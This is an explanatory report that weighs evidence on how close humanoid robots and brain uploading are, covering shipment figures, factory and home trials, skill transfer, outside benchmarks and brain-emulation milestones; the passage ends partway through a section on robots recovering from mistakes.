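# Are humanoid robots and brain uploading close? The evidence, and how to judge the claims

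## What does it mean to say that humanoid robots or brain uploading are near?

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms, a head and usually legs. Waseda University in Tokyo built one called WABOT-1 in the early 1970s, and several companies now sell humanoids to the public. Brain uploading is the proposal to scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it on a computer, which nobody has done for a person or any other animal.

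Predictions about both are hard to reconcile. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls investors who told him that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. He thinks the idea that humanoids will be able to step into people's manual jobs "any time within decades" is fantasy. Brooks has sold thousands of humanoids to factories, and his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has both experience and a commercial stake. On brain uploading, Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a human brain to run on a computer, probably within "the next few decades". Some of the disagreement is about the technology, but much of it comes from people using the same words for very different achievements.

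### Four meanings of "humanoid robots are here"

In the least demanding sense, humanoid robots are near once one has performed a task in a laboratory demonstration, on camera and in a place its makers chose. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the American company Figure shows its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The four-minute run combines 61 actions and, according to the company, involved no human intervention. This is hard because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and every step changes what it can reach. But one successful run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds or how it would do in another kitchen. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, warns that a skill that looks reliable in a demonstration may prove brittle in use. It recommends assuming that a skill does not carry over to new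 objects and places unless someone has shown that it does.

People may also say a robot is "here" because it is on sale. Rivière and Denain give a price of $13,500 for the G1, from the Chinese maker Unitree, and $20,000, or $500 a month, for 1X's Neo. These prices are evidence that a company can build the body at that cost, but they are very little evidence of what the robot can do by itself. When a developer had a G1 water some plants, it spilled water on the floor and poured it over the leaves. Neo has watered plants too, but Rivière and Denain thought it was probably not acting on its own. The usual alternative to a robot acting on its own is teleoperation, in which a person controls it remotely, either throughout or whenever it gets stuck. Teleoperation is a sensible way to collect training data and might make a decent service, but a teleoperated performance is mainly evidence about the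 robot's motors and hands, and hardly any about its software.

Paid work at scale is a stricter test. Customers have to keep paying for large numbers of robots over months because the robots do a job at an acceptable cost. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026), a trade report, lists the logistics firm GXO, the carmaker BMW and the electronics manufacturer Longcheer among the best-documented users of humanoids. It concludes overall that the industry "is scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor". Shipment figures don't measure how much work the robots do. Some working robots are also not humanoids, so they don't count towards the case for humanoids. Rivière and Denain give their top grade, "production deployment", to the picking of varied items in warehouses, but they base it on Amazon's Vulcan, which is a fixed arm, and a box-unloading machine from Boston Dynamics.

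The boldest claims promise general humanoid capability, which is the ability to do most manual tasks an ordinary adult can do, in places the robot has not seen, without help from a remote person. As Brooks points out, this is the whole commercial argument for the human shape. If one machine can do any existing job, nobody has to redesign the job or build a special machine for it. The opposite of general capability is narrow adaptation, which means learning one task or a small family of tasks from data collected for it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the software behind many recent robots, reports that several systems learn a new task from about 50 demonstrations. A company could repeat that for a hundred tasks and sell a very useful robot without coming near general capability.

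The gap between narrow and general ability is related to how robots get their skills. A traditional factory robot repeats a programmed movement. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes the typical layout. An encoder converts the images into numbers, a larger network already trained on pictures and text from the web combines those numbers with the instruction, and a final component turns the result into movements for the arm and gripper. Large models can do this only a few times a second, but a robot may need tens or hundreds of commands per second. The model therefore issues a short batch of future movements, which Kadam and Parsa call an action chunk, and the robot works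 through it before the next batch takes over. A humanoid also has to stay upright, so Figure uses three layers: a slow one that interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one that sets a target for every joint 200 times a second, and a third that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The main source of training data for such models is still people repeatedly teleoperating robots through a task. A robot trained this way is most reliable when the scene resembles those recordings.

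### From a wiring map to an upload

Claims about brain uploading also range from mapping a brain's wiring to copying a person. A brain works largely through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses and influence one another through junctions called synapses. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a person about 86 billion. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice.

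Such a wiring map is the first milestone, and researchers have reached it for some animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found complete connectomes for the worm and the fruit fly, but only pieces of about a cubic millimetre for mice and humans. The claim that scientists have mapped a brain is therefore true of a fly, but not yet of a mouse or a human. These maps come from electron microscopy, which shows little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. Anyone who wants to run a map as a program has to measure those properties in living animals or estimate them.

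The next milestone is a model that reproduces some behaviour. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built one from the fruit fly's connectome. According to Schons, the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread along the mapped connections. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The group kept most of the virtual brain silent to get a clean feeding response, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

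*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a program that imitates a brain from one that is a working copy of it. This roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and later work on the subject still uses it as a framework. It takes the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by mimicking how that machine works inside. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, while a brain emulation matches the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

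Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on everything a person wrote in a diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The language model fails because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. By this standard, a chatbot trained on someone's messages is a simulation, even if it is sold under another name. Usage elsewhere is looser, and even Schons is inconsistent. He calls language models successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he denies that they are brain simulators at all.

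There is also a strict version of the distinction. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its internal state $x$, which changes under some rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, and by the outputs $O$ that the state produces:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system simulates the first if the same inputs give the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably soon fail the output test, because brains very likely contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation would then do things that the original might equally well have done.

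Emulating a brain "at a chosen level of detail" depends on the large assumption that brains have some scale, between single atoms and the whole organ, below which a summary can stand in for the finer detail. Computers have such a scale. An old computer can be emulated from its stored bits and the rules for changing them, without modeling the electric currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have one too, and accept that if they don't, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

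The third milestone is a validated emulation of a species' brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the "species generic" level of success, where the model shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Schons's guide adds further conditions, including a verified wiring diagram, varied cell types, interacting chemical signals, a virtual body and plasticity (the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns and remembers). In October 2025, Schons judged that no existing brain model was fully accurate biologically. A model can contain every listed part and still make poor predictions about the animal, so it also has to be validated, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard tests for an emulation to pass.

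An upload is an emulation of one individual, with that individual's memories and dispositions. Sandberg and Bostrom say the emulation's activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that it should keep most of the original's memories and skills. For a pet, they suggest that someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. An upload probably requires better data than a generic model does, since an error that leaves typical human behaviour intact could still erase a memory.

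When anyone could build an upload is a separate question from whether it would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity as success criteria separate from the emulation of an individual, and then set both aside.

### How soon is near?

People who expect the same milestones at the same times can still disagree about whether humanoid robots are close, because they have different uses or timescales in mind. Suppose Marta runs a warehouse and Tomas wants help for his father, who is 84 and lives alone. They have watched the same dishwasher video and know the same prices. Both expect humanoids to be moving boxes in a few hundred warehouses by 2030, and both would guess 2045 for general humanoid capability. Marta says humanoid robots are close because she is thinking of a building whose shelves she can rearrange to suit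 the machine. Tomas says they are a long way off because he is thinking of his father's stairs and kitchen, with nobody else in the house. Even if they discuss only general capability, 2045 may seem close to Marta, whose firm signs twenty-year leases, but it is too late to help Tomas's father.

A claim that something is "near" needs both a milestone and a date. Here, near-term means within ten years, by the end of 2036, and far-future means after 2050. The years between are neither. These cut-offs are conventions, and someone making a different decision could reasonably choose others, but they make vague phrases easier to compare. The investors who spoke to Brooks were making a near-term claim about something close to general capability. Schons's "next few decades" is optimistic but not near-term, because a first human emulation in the 2050s would fit it. Even Brooks, who sounds the most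 sceptical, expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. He rejects the idea that they will soon match human hands.

The milestones are also unevenly spaced, so the date of one says little about when the next will come. A computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks in 1961, but robot hands are still far less dexterous than human hands. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. Almost forty years later, according to Schons, the best digital worms reproduced only a limited range of behaviour, often inaccurately.

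## What work do humanoid robots do today?

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them between July and September. Both figures are from the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported in Russian by INFOX.ru in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). They are consistent with the firm's August count of just over 22,000 for the first half of the year (Counterpoint Research, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was about 16,000, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

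The largest makers are all Chinese. The table's unit numbers for July to September are rough, because each is the maker's share multiplied by 16,000.

| Maker | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 (43%) | about 4,600 (28.8%) |
| Unitree | over 7,000 (31%) | about 4,200 (26.1%) |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 (4.4%) | about 3,200 (19.8%) |
| Galbot | over 1,100 (5%) | about 800 (5%) |
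| Booster Robotics | outside the top five | about 850 (5.3%) |
| Leju Robotics | 650 (2.9%) | outside the top five |

The American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026).

Most of these robots do no manual work for their buyers. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, data production or research. People remotely control many of the data production robots to record training examples. Reception, guiding and other services took about 19% of shipments. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, so roughly 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses.

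The growth since then has come mostly from theme parks, shops and public transport. The July–September total was about 5,000 above the quarterly average for the first half, and UBTECH accounts for more than half of the increase. UBTECH became known for factory robots, but INFOX.ru attributes its recent growth to a new line that interacts with visitors. INFOX.ru also cites Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi, who said that humanoids in factories, warehouses and logistics were still mostly in pilot projects.

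Other firms disagree about the totals. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

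The disagreement about how the robots are used matters more. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial" uses. Counterpoint's factory, warehouse and service categories total only 37%. Definitions could explain part of the gap, since hiring out a robot to dance in a shopping centre is also a commercial use. Counterpoint's split seems more informative, because its categories are narrower and IDC (2026) found something similar for 2025, when performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up over 85% of deployments.

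### Factories and warehouses

A few factory projects have produced some detail about the work itself, though nearly all the performance figures come from the robots' makers.

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has used two generations of Figure's robots. The first, Figure 02, spent about 11 months placing sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. When that project ended in late 2025, Figure said the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is an average of 72 parts an hour, over about as many hours as one full-time employee works in seven months. Figure's targets for the job were a cycle of 84 seconds, over 99% correct placements and no human interventions during a shift. These targets show what the factory needed, but they are weaker evidence of how the robots performed than a log of how often someone stepped in.

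The newer Figure 03 has taken over a different job at the plant, Boeriu (2026) reported in June in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*. It sorts incoming components and puts them into carts in the order the assembly line will need them. Automated vehicles then take the carts to the line, according to Сергеев (2026) in *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов*. The job suits a humanoid because the parts vary while the place and routine stay the same. Boeriu calls it a deployment, while eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) says BMW is expanding its "testing" of humanoids there and in Leipzig. News reports use both words for projects at this stage, so "deployed" in a headline is weak evidence that a robot has finished its trial.

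AgiBot's project with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer is more intensive but much shorter. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), which draws on an interview with AgiBot executives, reports that eight robots worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 on a tablet production line in Nanchang. They loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within a millimetre, and AgiBot said they told good products from faulty ones with 100% success. If all eight ran without a break, they worked about 1,150 hours in total, close to Figure 02's total over 11 months. But the article doesn't report how many products they handled, how fast they were compared with a human worker, or how often people intervened. It also calls the exercise "prototype validation", which describes it more fairly than the headline's "large-scale deployment".

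The most encouraging detail from Longcheer is the drop in setup time that AgiBot reported, from about four months for the first workstation to one to two weeks for later copies. If that holds elsewhere, a factory with fifty identical workstations could spread the cost of setting up the first one over all of them. A small workshop where every job is different would benefit little.

Xiaomi has published a failure rate for its humanoid robots, which few companies do. In March 2026 it said that the robots had fitted nuts in its electric car factory for three hours without human help, keeping to the line's 76-second cycle. They fitted the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time, which works out to one failure about every 13 minutes. That is a reasonably good research result, but a production line would need someone nearby to deal with the failures.

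The clearest figure for speed comes from a UBTECH executive, who told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A company has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so customers were probably not getting much more than that at the time. Carmakers and electronics firms are buying humanoids anyway. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which together with related services brought in 590.3 million yuan, nearly half of the company's revenue.

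The longest-running case in American warehouses is Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that carries plastic storage boxes for the logistics firm GXO in Georgia. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes there. The commercial contract dates from mid-2024, so the average was about 200 boxes a day across however many robots were in use. Agility's next customers include the farm-equipment maker AGCO, which plans to use Digit in a Kansas factory in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

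### Legs have improved faster than hands

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, covered the 21 kilometres in about 2 hours and 40 minutes, the pace of a slow amateur. It fell once and needed three battery changes, and most of the 21 robots that started did not finish. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, less than a third of the previous winning time and faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes.

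Robots have not made comparable progress in handling objects. UBTECH's worked at half human speed or less, and Xiaomi's failed on about one cycle in ten. Running is difficult because it requires balance and power, but it is also repetitive. The robot makes nearly the same movement thousands of times, touching only the ground, on a road its engineers can inspect beforehand. A robot that sorts car parts has to adjust to a different object, grip and position every few seconds, and dropping one part in ten is unacceptable.

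A race time is therefore good evidence about a robot's motors, cooling and balance, but very poor evidence about its usefulness at work. Some makers have concluded that many jobs don't need legs. Counterpoint Research describes Galbot's S1, built for heavy loads in factories and logistics, as a two-armed robot on wheels, and TechRepublic notes that wheels may give more stability at a lower cost in orderly workplaces. The shipment counts include wheeled robots like this, so they don't show how many walking robots were shipped.

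### Shops, hotels and homes

Service work is growing fastest, and it is often where outsiders find it hardest to tell how much the robot does by itself. Galbot's pharmacy robot project with the Chinese delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot into regular operation, according to INFOX.ru. A Galbot executive said the company had robots in about 200 stores across nearly 50 Chinese cities, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Pharmacies suit robots well because the packages are small, rigid and labelled, and the operator can arrange the shelves.

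Some companies now advertise that their robots work without a remote operator. KEENON, a Chinese maker of service robots, said in a press release that its humanoids prepared drinks and served customers "autonomously and without teleoperation" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a trade event in Shanghai. The claim may well be true, but this was a company demonstration. A hotel considering buying the robots would need to know how often staff had to step in during an ordinary month.

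1X, which makes the home robot Neo, has been unusually open about using remote staff to operate it. When the company began taking orders in October 2025, it said Neo would do simple things alone, such as opening doors, fetching objects and switching off lights. For chores Neo had not learned, owners could book a 1X employee to control it remotely while watching through its cameras. Owners could mark parts of the home as off limits and have the software blur people in the picture. Recordings of these sessions would also help train the robot.

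Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo around that time, and a person remotely controlled everything she saw it do. Loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. She tried a robot from before the first deliveries, so her test is a weak guide to how Neo performs at the end of 2026. But even with a person in control, the work was several times slower than doing it by hand, which suggests that the robot's hands and the operator's limited sense of touch were part of the problem, as well as its software.

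Teleoperation can still be a good business. A remote worker could help in several homes in one day without travelling, or do a dangerous job from a safe place. But if each robot needs its own operator whenever it works, the labour has moved elsewhere and the business must also pay for the machine. The economics change only when one person can look after many robots, which depends on how often each robot needs help.

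### What would be a better measure than shipments?

Shipment totals count robots whether or not they are put to work. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). One of its executives claimed that more than 1,000 were working in Chinese factories, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. By the company's own figures, about one robot in twenty was doing factory work. Zhan Kun, an AgiBot vice-president, told China Daily that the main obstacle to wider commercial use was finding jobs that make business sense, rather than building enough robots.

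What customers care about most is the cost of installing and running the robots and the return they get, according to Third Bridge, a firm that interviews industry experts for investors. A measure that follows from this is the human labour a robot saves after subtracting the human labour it uses. If a robot works for $H$ hours at a speed $s$ relative to a person, counting only tasks it completes correctly, and people spend $h$ hours controlling, resetting and repairing it, then the labour saved is

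$$L = sH - h$$

Suppose a warehouse robot works 16 hours a day at 40% of human speed, the middle of UBTECH's range, and needs two hours of human attention. It saves 4.4 hours of labour a day. If a remote operator has to control it the whole time, $h$ is 16 and the robot uses 9.6 more hours of labour than it replaces. In both cases it would count as one unit shipped and 16 hours in operation, so total operating hours can mislead too.

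To compare a robot with a worker's hourly wage, divide its full yearly cost by the hours of labour it saves in a year. If the first robot costs $30,000 a year and works 300 days, each hour it saves costs about $23. At 80% of human speed, with everything else the same, that drops to about $9. Modest gains in speed and reliability could therefore turn a poor purchase into a good one fairly suddenly, and this would be hard to predict from shipment figures. To do this calculation for a real robot, a buyer needs its speed, its success rate and the hours of human help it requires, measured over months by someone other than the maker.

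## How well do robot skills carry over to new tasks and places?

A robot that can unload the dishwasher in one home may fail in the home next door. Figure trained the model behind its four-minute dishwasher run on data from the place where the robot would work, and moving it elsewhere often meant collecting data again, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Collecting new data for each place might be acceptable in a factory with one workstation, but it isn't practical for a robot meant to work in any home. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, an American robot software company, describes doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

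### How a robot learns a task

Before a robot can fold towels, someone has to show it how. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, by the roboticist Benjie Holson, describes the two usual methods. A person either moves a second copy of the robot by hand while the working robot matches it, or wears a virtual-reality headset and has the robot follow their hands. The person repeats an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and joint movements.

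Videos of people doing chores are easier to collect than robot data because they don't require a robot. But they contain no motor commands, so engineers have to relate human hand movements to those of a robot with different fingers and joints. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robot learned from human video alone to find its way through cluttered rooms, following ordinary written or spoken instructions. That is encouraging, though walking around a sofa requires less precision than gripping a glass.

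A neural network then learns to copy the recordings. Roboticists call the trained network a policy. Let $o_i$ be the camera images and instruction at one moment, $a_i$ the movement the person made, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ the movement the network proposes. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network's internal numbers $\theta$ to minimise the average squared error over $N$ recorded moments:

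$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Recent systems use more elaborate formulas, but they still aim to reproduce what the person did.

Companies usually train robot models in two rounds. Pretraining uses a very large collection of recordings of many activities, and fine-tuning continues with a smaller collection for one task, such as folding towels. Models built on a network already trained on web data have a head start because they don't have to learn what a teapot is while learning to fill one, as Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

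Robots that learn by copying people get few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because most recordings show a competent person doing the job properly. If the gripper lands two centimetres too far left, the next camera image looks slightly unfamiliar, the next movement is likely to be slightly worse, and the errors build up. Reinforcement learning can correct this by giving the robot practice. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence has used this method to make its policies faster and more reliable. It takes many attempts, and somebody has to reset the task after each one, for example by crumpling the towels again.

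### Four kinds of carry-over

A robot that has learned to fold one towel on one table may then have to fold the same towel in a new position, a thicker towel, or a towel in another home, where the table height and lighting are different. Its owner may also ask it to hang the towel on a rail, which nobody has taught it to do. *X2Real* (2026), a test of robot policies in simulation, also lists changes in the wording of instructions and in the robot's body.

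New positions are generally the easiest for a robot to handle, because the people making the recordings can easily vary them. A few hundred recordings of crumpled towels, for example, cover many of the ways a towel can crumple. New objects and rooms require recordings from many places, or pretraining broad enough to replace them. An untaught task is harder still, since the recordings may contain nothing close to it. A general-purpose humanoid would have to handle new positions, objects, rooms and tasks all at once.

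Companies often describe a result as "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no training examples of whatever was new in the test. The term is informative only if you know what was new. For example, the room may be new to the robot even though it has trained on thousands of examples of the task.

### Fifteen chores, learned one at a time

In September 2025 Holson challenged roboticists to get a robot to do fifteen everyday chores, divided into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. He wanted uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as he had taken to demonstrate the tasks. The table shows which tasks robots had done by the time he set a harder second round.

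| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Enter by a push door with a round knob: done | Enter by a self-closing push door with a lever handle: not done | Enter by a self-closing pull door with a lever handle: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Fix the sleeve of a dress shirt, hang it and button it: not done |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Unlock a door with a key: done in an easier version |
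| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks: done | Use a dog poop bag: done | Peel an orange without tools: not done |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: done | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

IHMC Robotics won the bronze medal for doors with a time of 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled the socks. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published that December, describes how the company did the other ten tasks. Scientific American credits the company with eleven, apparently counting an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, against the rules. The robot also picked the key up from a table, although Holson had wanted someone to drop a keyring into its hand.

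The robots had arms with simple grippers rather than humanoid bodies, and for some tasks the robot stayed in one place. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its existing model, π0.6, on new data for each task, with less than nine hours of data for most tasks. On average, the fine-tuned models succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The company also trained an ordinary vision-and-language model, with no robot pretraining, on the same task data. It completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through. Pretraining on other robot tasks evidently made these chores much easier to learn.

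This adaptation is impressive but narrow. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and robots completed nearly all of them within three months. A company can apparently build a first working policy for a new chore from about a day of recordings. But the videos show successes, while the policies behind them failed almost half the time, and the exercise didn't test them elsewhere. Holson told Scientific American that changing the table, the lighting and the sock might be enough to make them fail.

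In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson sets a more demanding second round, which asks robots to separate an egg, hammer in a nail and put a cover on a duvet. He also added a ketchup spill because some readers had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge around more than they cleaned. The nail may be a good test, since Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* reported in August 2026 that humanoids had broken records in sprints and other sports but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

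### Three chores in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested the opposite combination, familiar tasks in unfamiliar places. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoids tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds there. It published the results on 17 September 2026 with a new model, Helix 2.5. The table uses the counts from Figure's chart, which 박정환 (2026) reproduced in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

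| Task | What the robot had to do | Without human-behaviour data | With human-behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, and spread the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
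| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is closer to 8%.

The robot failed a run if it put away twelve toys but missed the thirteenth, or if a person had to step in for safety. It had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. Staff used the same procedure for both versions of the model, scattering the toys and rumpling the bedding without a fixed arrangement. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was also blind, which presumably means that the scorers did not know which version they were watching.

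The robot had been trained on these chores, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore on recordings from other places, then used it unchanged in all 30 homes. The two versions had the same design and fine-tuning data, and differed only in that one was pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour, while the other had no pretraining. With 420 attempts, chance could plausibly move the 56% by about five points either way, so it can't explain the gap in success rates. Figure also says that Helix 2.5, with half as much fine-tuning data, matched the success rate its previous model had reached at a single site that model was trained for.

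This is probably the best public evidence so far that a humanoid can carry a household skill over to a stranger's home. But Figure chose the chores and the homes, and counted the successes itself. The reporter for 极客公园 thought the rented homes looked rather like 30 well-lit show flats. The company also says that no chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, but a small share of such a large collection can still be many hours. Figure claims to gather about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's recordings would be about 950 hours of a single chore, such as folding towels.

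Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure's chores were also easier than their names suggest. By comparison, making a bed in Holson's second round is only a bronze task, yet it includes a top sheet, a bottom sheet and decorative pillows.

### What do outside tests find?

Companies test different robots in different rooms under different rules, so nobody can rank the robots from the companies' own reports. Shared tests are meant to fix this, and one of the most useful in 2026 was RoboChallenge, a public platform that runs policies from many developers on real robots. Its Table30 test consists of 30 tabletop tasks across four kinds of robot.

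Developers can enter Table30 as specialists, with a separate policy for each task, or as generalists, with one policy that handles every task for a given robot. The generalist entry is closer to what a buyer of a household robot would want. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a generalist success rate of 45% for its own model in June, against 37% for DM0, the next best model it names. With credit for partial progress, the report's model scored about 60 out of 100.

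In April, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reported 33.6% on the eleven RoboChallenge tasks for one type of arm. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had presented a year earlier as able to work in unfamiliar homes, got 12.7%. The low score suggests that a model's ability to tidy unfamiliar kitchens is a poor guide to how it will do on tasks chosen by someone else. It doesn't refute the earlier demonstrations, because the tasks were different from the company's own and some included inserting one object into another.

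Even these scores are weak evidence of how robots handle untaught tasks, because developers know the 30 tasks in advance and train for them. *RoboColosseum* (2026), introduced in November, is better designed to test this. It connects more than 100 robots in the United States, Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and China, with full-time staff to run the trials and common rules for the hardware and tasks. Its Open Track tests policies on varied tasks in varied places without task-specific training. *RoboDojo* (2026) is smaller, with 18 real tasks and 42 simulated ones, but it measures abilities such as precision, memory and following unfamiliar instructions separately instead of combining them in a single success rate. A non-profit foundation keeps its leaderboard.

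In the most informative outside tests so far, robot arms doing known tasks on a table scored below 50%. A humanoid that also has to walk and keep its balance would be unlikely to do better.

### Why a success rate of 95% can be poor

Household jobs contain many steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole job. If a robot gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes occur independently of one another, it completes a job of $n$ steps with probability

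$$P = p^n$$

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time, but only 36% of the time if its per-step rate drops to 95%. To finish the job 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right 99.95% of the time, or make about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

The same formula gives a rough success rate per item for Figure's results. If each of about 14 toys counts as one step, a 40% chance of putting them all away implies a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. Although tidying had the lowest score of the three chores, the robot was probably more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel. To tidy the whole room 99% of the time, it would have to cut its failures from about one toy in 16 to about one in 1,400.

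It also helps with comparing tests that count different things. Sunday Robotics reported that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each attempt in that test was a single garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them in a basket. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. That is far above Figure's 62%, but the two tests used different robots, items and conditions.

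Real mistakes are not independent. A slippery table may spoil every towel in one home and none in the next, so an average of 56% could include homes where the robot nearly always works and others where it nearly always fails. The robot succeeded at least once in each of Figure's 30 homes, but it averaged only 14 attempts per home, spread over three chores, which is too few to predict how well it would work in a particular home.

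Robots can also notice a mistake and try again. If a robot repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

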